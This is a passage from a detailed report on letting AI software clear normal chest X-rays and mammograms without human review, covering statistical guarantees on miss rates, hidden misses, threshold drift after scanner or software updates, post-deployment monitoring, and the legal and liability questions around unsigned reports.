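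The guarantee holds only on average over many possible sets of calibration cases, so one hospital's true miss rate can exceed the tolerance. With 99 abnormal cases, the formula allows a 1% tolerance if the software clears none of them, since 1 ÷ 100 is 1%. The 3 ÷ n rule gives an upper limit of 3% for the same result. Both figures are correct. If many hospitals each set a threshold this way using 99 of their own abnormal cases, their true miss rates would average 1%, but about one hospital in 20 would exceed 3%.

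The value of a guarantee also depends on which error rate it covers. Sulman and colleagues set a target of 5% in *RetinaGuard*, and the software decided 37.7% of photographs without a person, including some it called abnormal. Unsafe automatic decisions made up 5.5% of all photographs, close to the target, but about 15% of those the software decided alone. The 15% is the relevant rate for a patient who received an automatic result. The guarantee failed on photographs from another population.

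The original method cannot guarantee the error rate among automated cases, because that rate can rise as the software becomes more cautious. If 100 cleared cases include one abnormal one, the residual rate is 10 per 1,000. A stricter threshold might remove 50 normal cases and leave the abnormal one, which doubles the rate. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, provides a guarantee for this error too, but with an added allowance:

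error rate among automated cases ≤ α + 2 × (1 − α) × K ÷ (n + 1)

This form applies when α is below 50%. n is the total number of calibration cases. Leaving out one case can move the threshold in the ranking, and K is the expected value of the largest such move, counted in places. With 10,000 cases, a target of 0.1% and a K of 5, the allowance is about 0.1%, so the guaranteed limit is about double the target. For rare diseases the allowance can easily exceed the target.

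A guarantee that holds across all patients as a group can offer little protection to those who are ill. Li and colleagues tested a related method that predicts a set of possible outcomes for each patient and clears the patient only if the set contains just the good outcome. They used it to predict death within two years among 123 people with lung cancer, 28 of whom died. The sets were meant to include the true outcome for 90% of patients and did so for 91%. After a correction for how common death was in this group, the method cleared more than half of the patients, including 39% of those who died.

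The reason is that errors can be concentrated among the few patients with the bad outcome. Li and colleagues show that an overall error limit of α protects at least this share of them:

1 − α ÷ prevalence

If α, the allowed error rate across all patients, is 10% and 22.8% of patients die, the guarantee ensures correct results for at least 56% of those who die, because all the errors could fall in that group. In screening where 0.7% of women have cancer, an overall guarantee of 99% correct results protects none of the women with cancer, because the software could clear every woman screened and still be right 99.3% of the time.

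Applying the guarantee separately to abnormal cases solves this, but it requires enough abnormal cases. When Li and colleagues applied it this way, the method cleared only 1.7% of the patients who died, mainly because it sent 96% of all patients for human review. At a tolerance of 10%, the method needs at least 9 abnormal calibration cases, and their calibration groups averaged 7. A tolerance of 1% needs at least 99, which would mean screening about 14,000 women, and 0.1% needs at least 999, or about 143,000 women. Separate guarantees for different groups would require that many cancers in each group.

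Other recent applications show that strict guarantees can make a method less useful. *Radiation-Preserving Selective Imaging for Pediatric Hip Dysplasia* (2025) uses a conformal method to decide which infants can skip an X-ray after an ultrasound scan. A cautious rule with a 10% error allowance on each of two ultrasound measurements spared almost no infants the X-ray. A looser rule with a 35% allowance spared about 43%, but missed more cases. Building the guarantee into training can recover some of the lost usefulness. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) did this for software that outlines tumours, which cut false positives by 23% to 42% compared with adding the guarantee afterwards.

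### Misses that a study cannot see

All these calculations assume the count of misses is accurate. A study can undercount misses because of which cases it includes, how it decides which are abnormal, or how long it follows patients.

**Enriched samples.** Researchers often add abnormal cases to a dataset because collecting them one by one takes years. The American and Australian mammograms that Shafie and colleagues used were enriched this way and contain about 4% cancers. Enrichment makes n larger, but the added cases may be easier to detect than those in ordinary practice. Suppose software misses 5 of 100 consecutive cancers. If researchers add 400 obvious cancers and the software catches them all, the miss rate falls from 5% to 1% even though the software hasn't changed. The 3 ÷ n rule doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the study's cancers are typical.

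Radiologists' routine reports are the cheapest reference standard for a validation study, but they omit findings that the radiologists missed. *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs (CXRs)* cites evidence that readers overlook 19% of early lung cancers that appear as nodules. If the software clears an X-ray with an overlooked cancer, a study that relies on the reports counts that as correct. In the 2024 Danish study, the software and the radiologist who wrote the original report both missed a 49-year-old woman's broken rib, and the study recorded the error only because two radiologists had reread the X-rays.

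Some studies, including those of AutoPap and of English retinal photographs, recheck only the cases where software and people disagree, so they leave out whatever both missed. Statisticians call the error caused by this partial verification "verification bias". Topff and colleagues reviewed 5,289 disagreements and left the other 19,815 X-rays unchecked. That suited their search for radiologists' misses, but the results cannot be used to calculate the software's miss rate.

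A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 X-rays are abnormal and the original reports identify 850 of them. The software clears 50 abnormal X-rays, of which the reports had identified 20 and missed 30:

| Reference standard | Known abnormal X-rays | Known software misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 850 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Reports, with disagreements checked | 970 | 20 | 2.1% |
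| Every X-ray checked | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |

Checking the X-rays on which the software and the reports disagree makes the software look better than it does when judged against the reports alone. The check adds the 120 abnormal X-rays that the software caught and the reports missed, but none of the 30 that both missed.

**Short follow-up.** In breast screening, some of the cancers that both radiologists and software missed are found only during follow-up. Shafie and colleagues used a Canadian dataset in which a woman is classed as cancer-free only after at least two years without an interval cancer. Bernstein and colleagues counted diagnoses within one year, so they could have missed slower-growing tumours that were already visible. Longer follow-up also includes cancers that nobody could have seen at screening, so researchers have to review the original images, as the Bergen and Swiss teams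 did.

A study can find every miss and still make the miss rate look small by dividing by all cases. *Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* tested software on 14,057 outpatient X-rays, about 29% of which showed disease that needed action. It reports a miss rate of 0.3% of all cases. Those misses, about 45, are 1.1% of the abnormal X-rays and about 1.5% of those that the software cleared.

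Experts can estimate the hidden misses by rereading a random sample of the X-rays that both the software and the report called normal. If there were 5,000 of these in the made-up example, including the 30 shared misses, a sample of 500 would contain about 3 misses, but it could contain none. By the 3 ÷ n rule, finding none in 500 X-rays is still consistent with a miss rate of 0.6%, which is 30 in 5,000.

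## Whether the threshold holds in use and how misses would be noticed

A threshold chosen on past cases keeps its miss rate only while new cases resemble the old ones. Conformal guarantees depend on the same assumption. After a distribution shift, such as from a new scanner or a software update, the same threshold may clear more, fewer or different cases.

### A threshold from 2016 tested in 2023

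Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography software in the NHS in two stages. They first ran it on 115,973 stored mammograms, mostly from 2016, and followed the women for 39 months. The software decided independently whether to recall each woman. It found 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with the reader's 95.2%. Both sensitivities look low because the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screens or at the next screening round. The software flagged 91.3% of the cancers found at the original screening.

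Kelly and colleagues then ran the software on 9,266 new mammograms at 12 London sites between November 2023 and February 2024, without letting it affect anyone's care. After about two weeks, it was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, nearly twice its rate of 6.5% on the stored mammograms. The first human readers were recalling 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers reset the thresholds using the new data, and the software's recall rate fell to 6.7% at the first service but only to 10.0% at the second.

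The software still ranked cases well, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both stages when the researchers measured it the same way. A newer scanner probably caused part of the shift. Among the stored mammograms, the software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on Hologic's Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on the older Lorad Selenia. The older machine produced 77,840 of those mammograms and the newer one 4,692, so a threshold that suited the whole set mainly suited the older machine. The mix of cases had also changed.

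For automation, a rise in scores is safer than a fall. If scores rose at the low end too, fewer mammograms would fall below the threshold and radiologists would have more to read. If scores fell there, the software would clear more mammograms, including more with cancer. Kelly and colleagues studied only the threshold for recall, so their results do not show what happened at the low end. The live stage also included only 73 screen-detected cancers, so even if the software had missed none of them, its true miss rate could have been as high as 4%.

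### New scanners and software updates

A screening service in Aberdeen saw a larger shift with Mia, the product later used in the GEMINI study. Mia's supplier had calibrated it on several machines, including the Lorad Selenia, but Aberdeen used the Selenia Dimensions. At the supplier's threshold, Mia would have recalled 48% of women. With a threshold reset on local data, it recalled 8% to 13% of women each month. After a routine software update to the mammography machines, that rose to 24% to 39%.

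The Royal College of Radiologists presents this case as a warning to hospitals in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) reports that the update had changed the sharpness of the images, but that the difference was hardly visible to the human eye. Human readers in Aberdeen performed about as well after the update as before, so their results did not reveal the software change.

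Aberdeen ended up with two thresholds on Mia's scale of 0 to 1, about 0.27 for machines with the old software and 0.43 for those with the new. A service that used 0.43 for every machine would treat a score of 0.35 as too low for a recall, even on machines with the old software, where it is high enough. The same mistake with an automation threshold could cause scans showing cancer from those machines to be reported as normal without human review.

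Such mixtures are common. Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 UK mammography machines in 2023 and early 2024. The machines were of seven models, each running between two and seven versions of the manufacturer's software. Siemens machines used from 80% to 150% of the standard X-ray dose, and one centre appeared to have its own image processing, which carried the centre's name. In a separate set of 26 Hologic machines that one hospital physics department had tested over 14 years, between two and six software versions were in use at any one time.

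None of the 498 machines was a Lorad Selenia, which produced two thirds of Kelly and colleagues' stored mammograms. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a mammography dataset of about 40,000 studies, more than half of them from the Lorad Selenia. Confirming that a woman was free of cancer takes years, so researchers need old images, and validation data will always lag behind the machines in use.

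Mackenzie and colleagues did not run any AI software, but other evidence suggests that such settings matter. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) covers 28,278 mammograms read by radiologists and by 11 leading models from a research competition. Increasing X-ray exposure by one standard deviation lowered the specificity of the combined models by 4.5 percentage points, with no clear effect on radiologists. Pressing the breast harder lowered radiologists' specificity but had no clear effect on the models. The models were not commercial products, which may respond differently.

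Updates to the AI software can also change which cancers it clears. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The table counts scores of 1 to 7 as low risk, as the Córdoba trial did:

| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations scored low risk | 80,136 (68.1%) | 80,483 (68.4%) |
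| Screen-detected cancers among them | 32 | 10 |
| Interval cancers among them | 61 | 67 |

With the newer version, about two thirds fewer screen-detected cancers would have gone unread, but the automated share would have risen by only 0.3 percentage points. An update that left more of these cancers unread could be just as hard to detect from that share. The newer version also did worse on some cancers, lowering the scores of 11 that the older version had given the top score of 10. Both radiologists had found three of those 11 suspicious.

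A supplier can check an update to its own software by running the old and new versions on stored images of cancers, as Larsen and colleagues did. This does not work for a new scanner, because there are no stored images of cancers from it yet. By the 3 ÷ n rule, showing a miss rate below 1% on the new scanner would take 300 cancers with no misses, which would mean screening about 43,000 women.

*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* proposes a way to correct a model's scores without diagnoses for the new images. In its experiments, AUROC changed little on images from new sites, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold varied widely. The method restores that balance by matching the distribution of new scores to the distribution in the validation data. It works if the images have changed but the mix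 of patients has not. If a hospital starts to receive sicker patients, scores should rise, and lowering them to match the validation data would lead the AI to report more abnormal images as normal.

### Patient subgroups

A threshold can also hold on average while failing for one group of patients. Kelly and colleagues compared Google's software with the first human reader by age, ethnicity, deprivation and breast density, and found no consistent disadvantage. In two groups, the software failed the noninferiority test, which allowed a difference of five percentage points, but both groups had few cancers. Among women of mixed ethnicity, the software's sensitivity was 4.8 points lower, a difference of one woman among 21 with cancer. In the most deprived tenth of areas, it was 7 points higher, with a confidence interval from 10 points lower to 24 points higher.

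The researchers estimate that a firm answer requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, which they say would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At the study's own detection rate, it would take about 20,000 to 26,000. A margin of five percentage points is also too wide for automation. If software missed 3% of cancers overall but 7% in one group, it could pass the test even though cancers in that group were more than twice as likely to go unread as cancers overall.

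The women most likely to differ may also be missing from the data. Kelly and colleagues left out women without cancer who had not returned for a later screen, which they acknowledge may have excluded some who find it hard to attend. Derek Nguyen of Duke University points out in Healthcare in Europe that few databases used to train mammography software are demographically diverse, and that the FDA does not require diverse data for validation. For chest X-rays, Nash and colleagues note that some studies have found lower sensitivity in minority ethnic groups.

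### Errors with no human report to contradict them

The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to track how often the software disagrees with radiologists' reports. In its example, a rise in disagreement about collapsed lungs from 3% to 8% over two audits would prompt a review. Nash and colleagues warn that such audits would no longer be possible once radiologists stopped reporting the images.

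Such audits depend heavily on human reports to identify possible misses. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026, *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*) ran a commercial product, Annalise CXR, in the background at five NHS hospital sites for a year while staff reported every X-ray as usual. The software classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal. Experts reviewed those where the written report disagreed and found 31 clinically significant misses, most of them subtle or hidden behind other structures.

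Storey and colleagues report a significant miss rate of 0.05%, which is the 31 significant misses divided by all the X-rays. Among the X-rays the software called normal, the rate was 0.25%. If the software had issued the reports alone, this comparison would not have revealed any of the 31 misses.

Monitoring is often weak even where radiologists still read every image. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release. Ten participants interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* said they were not monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were at an early stage. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current practice as largely manual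 and reactive, relying on informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports.

### The ChestLink audit in Birmingham

Before switching to automatic reports, a hospital can measure the software's errors by running it on old X-rays that radiologists have already reported. University Hospital Birmingham did this with ChestLink on X-rays from 2018. Aditya Kale, who led the audit and is one of Nash's co-authors, described it in *Dr. Aditya Kale*, an interview on the website of the manufacturer, Oxipit.

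The hospital had taken nearly 200,000 chest X-rays that year, of which 140,000 were suitable for ChestLink. The software reported just under 15,000 of these, or 10.5%, as normal. When its result differed from the original report, the team examined the case more closely. Kale gives a disagreement rate of 4%, which fell to 1% after a consultant radiologist's review.

The 1% is probably the share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal, although Kale describes it as the share of abnormal cases that ChestLink missed. AuntMinnie reported a UK comparison from the same hospital in which the software and the original report disagreed on 4.3% of cleared X-rays. If the 1% also refers to cleared X-rays, about 150 of the 15,000 were abnormal, a residual rate of 10 per 1,000. About 77,000 of the 140,000 X-rays were not normal, so the miss rate would be about 0.2%.

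Most of the 150 were probably minor, since the UK comparison found 1.5 clinically significant misses per 1,000 cleared X-rays. The audit, like the Finnish study of ChestLink, could not find abnormalities that both the software and the original report missed. The team was still modelling what each miss would have meant for the patient.

Kale thought that full use straight away "might be a step too far" and wanted the software to run for a period without affecting care first. Kale also warned that the same error rate would affect far more patients if the whole NHS used the software, and that results from Birmingham might not apply in Glasgow, where patients and diseases differ. An audit of 2018 images cannot show how ChestLink performs on scanners bought since then.

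### How many cases radiologists would have to re-read

Once automation starts, radiologists can re-read a random sample of the automated stream, as Nash and colleagues suggest. This is the most direct check, but misses are so rare that the sample has to be large. Suppose the residual rate doubles from 0.5 to 1 per 1,000. The number of cases needed to detect the rise is approximately:

cases to re-read ≈ (1.645 × √p₀ + 0.84 × √p₁)² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

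Here p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one, both as proportions. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With p₀ = 0.0005 and p₁ = 0.001, the formula gives about 16,000 cases.

Detecting a doubling of any low miss rate takes a sample large enough to contain about 8 misses at the old rate, and therefore about 16 at the new one. An alarm set at 13 or more misses would detect the doubling about 80% of the time. If the rate had not changed, it would give a false alarm about 6% of the time.

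| Automated stream | Residual rate per 1,000 | Re-read cases needed to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian mammograms, 70% automated | 0.15 | 53,500 |
| Example of 100,000 women | 0.32 | 25,000 |
| Córdoba trial | 0.55 | 14,600 |
| Birmingham X-rays, significant misses only | 1.5 | 5,300 |

In the example of 100,000 women, 25,000 re-readings would cover 38% of the 65,000 cleared mammograms and use about a fifth of the 130,000 readings saved by no longer double-reading them. If radiologists re-read only 5% of cleared mammograms in a programme screening 100,000 women a year, a doubling could take nearly eight years to detect. Birmingham would have to re-read about a third of a year's cleared X-rays.

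These figures assume that the re-readers find every miss. In the Córdoba trial, a single re-reader might have found only about half of the unread cancers. At that rate, the sample needed to detect a rise from 0.5 to 1 miss per 1,000 would grow from 16,000 to about 29,000. A programme that used both 2D mammography and tomosynthesis would also need a separate sample for tomosynthesis, where the Córdoba software may have missed more cancers.

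Radiologists could save effort by re-reading the cases closest to the threshold. In the Norwegian data, 86 of the 107 unread cancers at the 70% share were in the 20% of examinations just below the threshold. Sampling only from this group would reduce the number of re-readings from 53,500 to about 19,000. But it would not reveal a fault that gave obvious cancers very low scores, so the programme would still need to re-read a random sample of the rest.

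### Cancer detection rates and later diagnoses

A programme already counts the cancers it finds, but that number would fall only slightly if the software's misses doubled. In the example of 100,000 women, the software clears 21 of the 700 cancers. If radiologists find all the others, the detection rate is 6.79 per 1,000 women. With 42 misses, it would be 6.58.

Chance alone commonly moves the yearly count of cancers by about 26 in either direction, more than the 21 lost. An alarm with a 5% chance of going off by mistake would detect the doubling only about one year in five. Raising the chance of detection to 80% would require data on about 940,000 women. Even then, a real change of 3% could have another cause, such as more women attending for the first time.

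Linking the automated stream to a cancer registry takes no reading time. Missed cancers eventually appear as interval cancers or at the next screen, and experts can then check whether the original image showed them. But most interval cancers with low scores would have occurred even if a human had read the images. At the 70% share in Norway, about 1.03 per 1,000 cleared women had a cancer found at that screening or within two years. If twice as many screen-detected cancers went unread, this would rise only to about 1.18.

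Detecting that rise would require following about 300,000 cleared women, even if every missed cancer appeared within two years. Norway screens about 250,000 women a year, so it would need about 20 months of screening and two more years of follow-up. Expert review could shorten this by excluding cancers that nobody could have seen. The UK screens women every three years, so later diagnoses would take longer to appear there.

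Records can also be incomplete. Kelly and colleagues found that local NHS databases were missing some interval cancers, so they added known cases until each service's interval cancer rate matched the rate recorded for it in the national system. For chest X-rays, a cancer registry would reveal missed lung tumours but not missed pneumonia or collapsed lungs.

Incident reports depend on someone realising that an earlier image had already shown the disease. The Royal College of Radiologists asks hospitals to use the UK regulator's Yellow Card scheme to report errors that harmed or nearly harmed a patient. Nash and colleagues expect such reports to be insufficient because hospitals seldom report problems with medical devices. One report can still reveal a kind of error that nobody knew about, such as a tumour in a place the software does not check, but it cannot show how common the error is.

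### Monitoring scores

A hospital can check the scores every day without waiting for a diagnosis. If the software normally clears 65% of mammograms, chance would seldom move the share by more than about three percentage points in a batch of 1,000. A shift as large as Aberdeen's would soon be obvious, and Kelly and colleagues found theirs within about two weeks. Smaller shifts are harder to detect because the software's and the human readers' recall rates varied considerably from week to week.

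Score monitoring works when a new scanner or update moves many scores at once, but not when the software starts to miss a few more cancers and everything else stays the same. In the example of 100,000 women, moving another 21 cancers below the threshold would raise the automated share only from 65.00% to 65.02%. This can happen with real software. In Larsen and colleagues' results, the two versions of Transpara cleared nearly the same share of examinations but very different numbers of cancers.

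### Vara's monitoring system, ATMON

Vara credits its certificate largely to a monitoring system called ATMON, short for Autonomous-Triage Monitoring. The system sets the threshold at each site and watches for changes there, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. It tracks equipment, cancer detection rates, recall rates, the technical state of the system and daily performance signals. If these move outside defined limits, it returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara says it has tracked every case in clinical use since 2019. According to MedTech Dive, Vara offers ATMON to all its customers, including those who do not use automatic reports.

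A system like this could probably detect a change such as Aberdeen's. Each mammogram includes a record of the machine's model and software version, so ATMON could return a site to human reading as soon as either changed. The record can be hard to read, though. Mackenzie and colleagues found that every manufacturer stores its image-processing settings in a different place, and that some Hologic records have up to 145 parts.

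A rise in misses with no visible change in equipment or scores would be much harder to detect. Of the signals Vara lists, only the cancer detection rate responds directly to missed cancers, and a single site screens far fewer than the 940,000 women needed to detect a doubling in the example. Vara's software processes more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany, so pooling data from all its sites there could reach that number in about four months. Pooling would help only if the sites were using automatic reports and the same fault affected them all.

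Vara's announcement gives no limits for the signals and no estimate of how many extra misses would occur before ATMON reacted. No known published test has required the system to detect a rise in missed cancers.

The closest published evidence is a conference abstract on an earlier monitoring system. *Prospective post-marketing surveillance of AI for breast cancer screening in clinical practice* (Byng, Bunk and colleagues, 2022) followed six German screening units for nine months. Five of its eight authors worked for Vara. It compared 23,453 examinations that radiologists read with the software and 37,019 that they read without it. The odds of finding a cancer were 11% higher with the software, but the confidence interval ran from 6% lower to 31% higher. Doubling the misses in the example would lower detection by 3%, which is within that range.

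Radiologists read all the mammograms in that study. Vara could use such records to test ATMON. It could treat the cases the software scored low as unread, add known cancers to them and measure how long the system took to react.

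## Who may sign a normal report

No hospital or screening programme has publicly confirmed sending out normal reports from ChestLink or Vara's software without human review, although both products are certified for this use in Europe. A certificate lets a company sell a device for a stated purpose, but national law and medical guidelines still determine who has to sign the report.

### What the European certificates permit

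Before a company can sell a higher-risk medical device in the EU, a notified body must check that the device meets EU rules. Notified bodies are independent organisations that national governments designate for this work. Both products are in Class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk. Sectra (2026), the Swedish imaging company that completed its purchase of Oxipit that April, explains that the certificate for such a device confirms that it complies with the rules and can be sold in the European Economic Area.

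ChestLink received its certificate in March 2022, for chest X-rays without abnormalities. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* reported that ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays in supervised pilots with "zero clinically relevant errors". This is hard to reconcile with later results. If ChestLink cleared a tenth of those X-rays and missed significant findings at the rate seen in the UK comparison (1.5 per 1,000 cleared), it would have missed about 75. Oxipit may have defined a relevant error more narrowly, or reviewers may have overlooked some errors.

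Vara's certificate dates from September 2026 and covers only organised breast screening, so the software may not report alone on women who come to a clinic with symptoms. According to VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), a copy of the press release on an investor's website, Vara's products are certified for both 2D mammography and tomosynthesis. It is unclear from the announcement whether the software may issue automatic normal reports for both. That matters because most of the unread cancers in the Córdoba trial were in tomosynthesis examinations.

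Vara cites the PRAIM study for the certificate, but PRAIM tested AI-supported reading, not AI reporting normal scans without human review. The notified body that issued the certificate may have seen other evidence. Vara has not named that body, as The Next Web points out, so outsiders cannot ask it what it relied on.

Vara writes that programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow". Adoption depends on national guidelines, some of which do not allow it. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, favour double reading with AI support and suggest that programmes should not replace double reading with a single AI-supported reader. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on evidence of very low certainty, so they could change. Neither covers leaving mammograms unread by a human.

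### Where hospitals use ChestLink

In 2022 Oxipit expected ChestLink to start reporting without supervision in early 2023. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, which has worked with the company since 2018, still has a doctor validate every report. Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows* describes tests there on about 20,000 chest X-rays, in which ChestLink could have reported 15% to 20% as normal with a sensitivity of 99.9%. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and a doctor spends three to four minutes on each. If doctors didn't read the ones ChestLink reported as normal, Leiden would save at most 170 to 310 hours a year, or one to two months of one doctor's work.

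The hospital is also studying a lower sensitivity, which would clear more X-rays. Early pilots are testing whether radiographers or physician assistants could check the cleared ones first, which would keep a human reader while freeing radiologists' time.

In 2025, the Vestre Viken hospital trust in Norway began a pilot in which ChestLink drafts normal reports for radiologists. Line Tveiten, the trust's implementation leader, called use without radiologist review a "future goal" in Oxipit's announcement (2025).

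Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania, which performs 110,000 chest X-rays a year, may come closer to autonomous reporting. It uses ChestLink in check-ups for employees, drivers and people going to work abroad. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that healthy patients can go home quickly after the examination. Either automatic reports or a doctor's prompt confirmation of the software's results would make this possible. Sectra's *Q&A* (2026) on the purchase presents autonomous reporting, with suitable clinical oversight, as something hospitals will need, but names no hospital that already uses it.

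### The human signature in UK law

The UK's Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, known as IR(ME)R, require every X-ray examination to have an identified referrer, practitioner and operator. The referrer requests the examination, the practitioner decides whether it justifies the radiation, and operators carry out the practical work. Nash and colleagues explain that a human operator must be the final signatory of the report, so AI reports that no human has reviewed are currently illegal in the UK.

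The regulations also treat a report as a clinical evaluation that covers what the result means for the patient. Software that receives only the image cannot provide this for the smoker with a cough and weight loss. Having a radiologist sign a thousand automatic reports without opening the images would not help much, because nobody would have evaluated the patients' results.

Someone other than a radiologist may sign a normal report. Trained radiographers already report many X-rays in the UK, so a hospital could lawfully have them confirm the images the software reports as normal, as Leiden is considering. A person would still have to spend time on every image.

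IR(ME)R applies only to examinations that use ionising radiation, so it covers mammograms and chest X-rays but not retinal photographs or pathology slides. Scotland's software can therefore filter out normal eye photographs without conflicting with the regulations, and automatic reports on bowel biopsies would not require them to be amended first.

When Nash and colleagues published their article in April 2026, Parliament had not exempted AI from the need for a human signature. They want regulators, hospitals and companies to agree what level of safety would justify an exemption. The UK's medicines and devices regulator is separately revising its rules for AI products, but clearer rules on which products companies may sell would not remove the need for a signature.

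### Automated decisions and human oversight

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept after leaving the EU, also limits decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Nash and colleagues describe it as a right to opt out and conclude that hospitals would need a way to send some patients' images to a human reader.

The EU rule requires more than an opt-out for solely automated decisions that use health data. These generally need the patient's explicit consent or a law that allows them for reasons of substantial public interest. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the British rule for many other kinds of decision but kept similar limits for health data.

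It is debatable whether a normal report counts as a decision. In breast screening it probably does, because the result leads directly to a letter telling the woman she needs no further tests. After a chest X-ray, the doctor who requested it decides what to do next. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. A hospital where doctors routinely accept automatic normal reports might therefore fall under Article 22 even though a doctor sees each patient.

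The EU AI Act treats AI in medical devices of this class as high-risk. Article 14 requires people to be able to monitor such a system, override it and stop it, but the EU has deferred this duty for medical devices until 2 August 2028, according to The Next Web. Oxipit cites the Act and Dutch medical law as reasons why a doctor in Leiden has to validate each ChestLink result. Since Article 14 does not yet apply to ChestLink, and does not require a doctor to approve every result, the need for validation probably comes from Dutch law.

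Vara describes its approach as keeping a human "on the loop", meaning that people supervise the system and can intervene but do not approve each report. In its press release, Vara presents the ATMON monitoring system as the human oversight that the Act will require. But ATMON is software, so human oversight depends on who responds to its warnings and whether they come in time.

### The US position

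In the United States, software that reports normal cases by itself does not count as triage software, so a company would need a separate authorisation from the FDA. The agency has granted such authorisations outside radiology, for AutoPap in 1998 and for IDx-DR in April 2018. IDx-DR reads retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy in primary care without a clinician interpreting the result. (Oxipit's announcement four years later wrongly called ChestLink the first approved imaging AI to make diagnoses autonomously.)

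No comparable approval is known in the United States for software that reports mammograms or chest X-rays without human review. Vara describes its certificate as the first anywhere for reporting screening mammograms this way. When Sectra agreed to buy Oxipit in March 2026, Sectra's chief executive, Torbjörn Kronander, spoke of "advancing the necessary regulatory approvals" to sell the products in more countries. The exemption from FDA review that RSNA opposed in 2026 did not cover software that reports cases alone, so such software would still have needed review.

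Federal quality rules require the written report of every mammogram to name the physician who interpreted it. A report that no physician had any part in could not meet that requirement. Before a clinic could let AI report normal mammograms alone, the FDA would have to authorise a product and the government would have to change the rules.

### Who answers for a missed finding

No court is known to have ruled on a missed finding in a scan that software cleared and nobody read. Nash and colleagues write that the UK has no established framework for errors made by AI. The instructions for most radiology software make the healthcare professional who uses it responsible for every resulting decision. That works if a radiologist looks at the image and can disagree with the software, but in an automated stream no radiologist does. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible, and others the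 hospital that chose to use the software.

Blame should probably depend on why the software missed the finding. If the software cannot recognise a mass at the root of the lung, only the manufacturer could have corrected that, although a hospital that knew about the gap should have kept such cases for a radiologist. If a hospital updates its scanners and keeps the old threshold, as Aberdeen might have done, it is at least partly to blame. A doctor who does nothing more after a normal report on a smoker who is losing weight could be at fault, whether software or a radiologist wrote the report.

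The hardest negligence cases would involve faint tumours. A patient who sues usually has to show that a competent professional would have avoided the error. Most of the unread cancers in Córdoba had been detected by only one of the two standard readers, so a hospital could argue that a competent radiologist might also have missed them. The patient could reply that the hospital was negligent in having nobody read the images. That argument would be stronger where guidelines still recommend two readers.

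Patients can also claim from the manufacturer under product liability law. A revised EU directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. Patients don't have to prove negligence, but they do have to show that the product was defective. If a company states that its software misses 2% of cancers, one missed cancer does not prove a defect. An actual miss rate of 4% might, but measuring it would take far more cases than one patient or hospital has.

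A patient harmed by a miss within the stated rate might therefore be unable to win a claim against anyone. Hospitals and manufacturers could address this by agreeing in advance who pays, or by insuring against such misses. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its misdiagnoses and carry insurance. Leiden is working with lawyers and regulators on insurance, records of what the software did, and rules for doctors to override it.

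Patients tend to want a doctor to be responsible. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, a survey of 162 people attending hospital for scans, 71% said doctors should be responsible for decisions involving AI. AuntMinnie's *Most patients want to know if AI being used for imaging reports* describes an Irish survey in which 656 of 1,024 patients (64%) said both the radiologist and the AI would be at fault if both read a scan and the result was wrong. If AI issued a normal report automatically, no radiologist would have read the scan, so these patients would not have the doctor they expect to share the blame.

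### What patients and the public accept

Nash and colleagues write that only 5% of respondents in a Royal College of Radiologists survey endorsed autonomous AI. They cite a 2023 article on patients' perspectives, which cannot be the source because the survey took place later. The figure comes from the Royal College of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025), for which the polling company J.L. Partners questioned 1,021 adults in Great Britain in December 2024. They were members of the public, not a sample of patients, and had to choose the statement closest to their view:

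| Statement | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| The radiologist examines the scan, with AI as a tool | 39% |
| AI works independently, but a doctor checks its results afterwards | 36% |
| Doctors examine scans without AI | 13% |
| AI works independently to detect illness, without radiologists' input | 5% |
| Don't know | 7% |

So the 5% includes only people who preferred full autonomy to every other arrangement, not those who would tolerate it but preferred a doctor's check. The statement also covered all scans, not just clearly normal ones.

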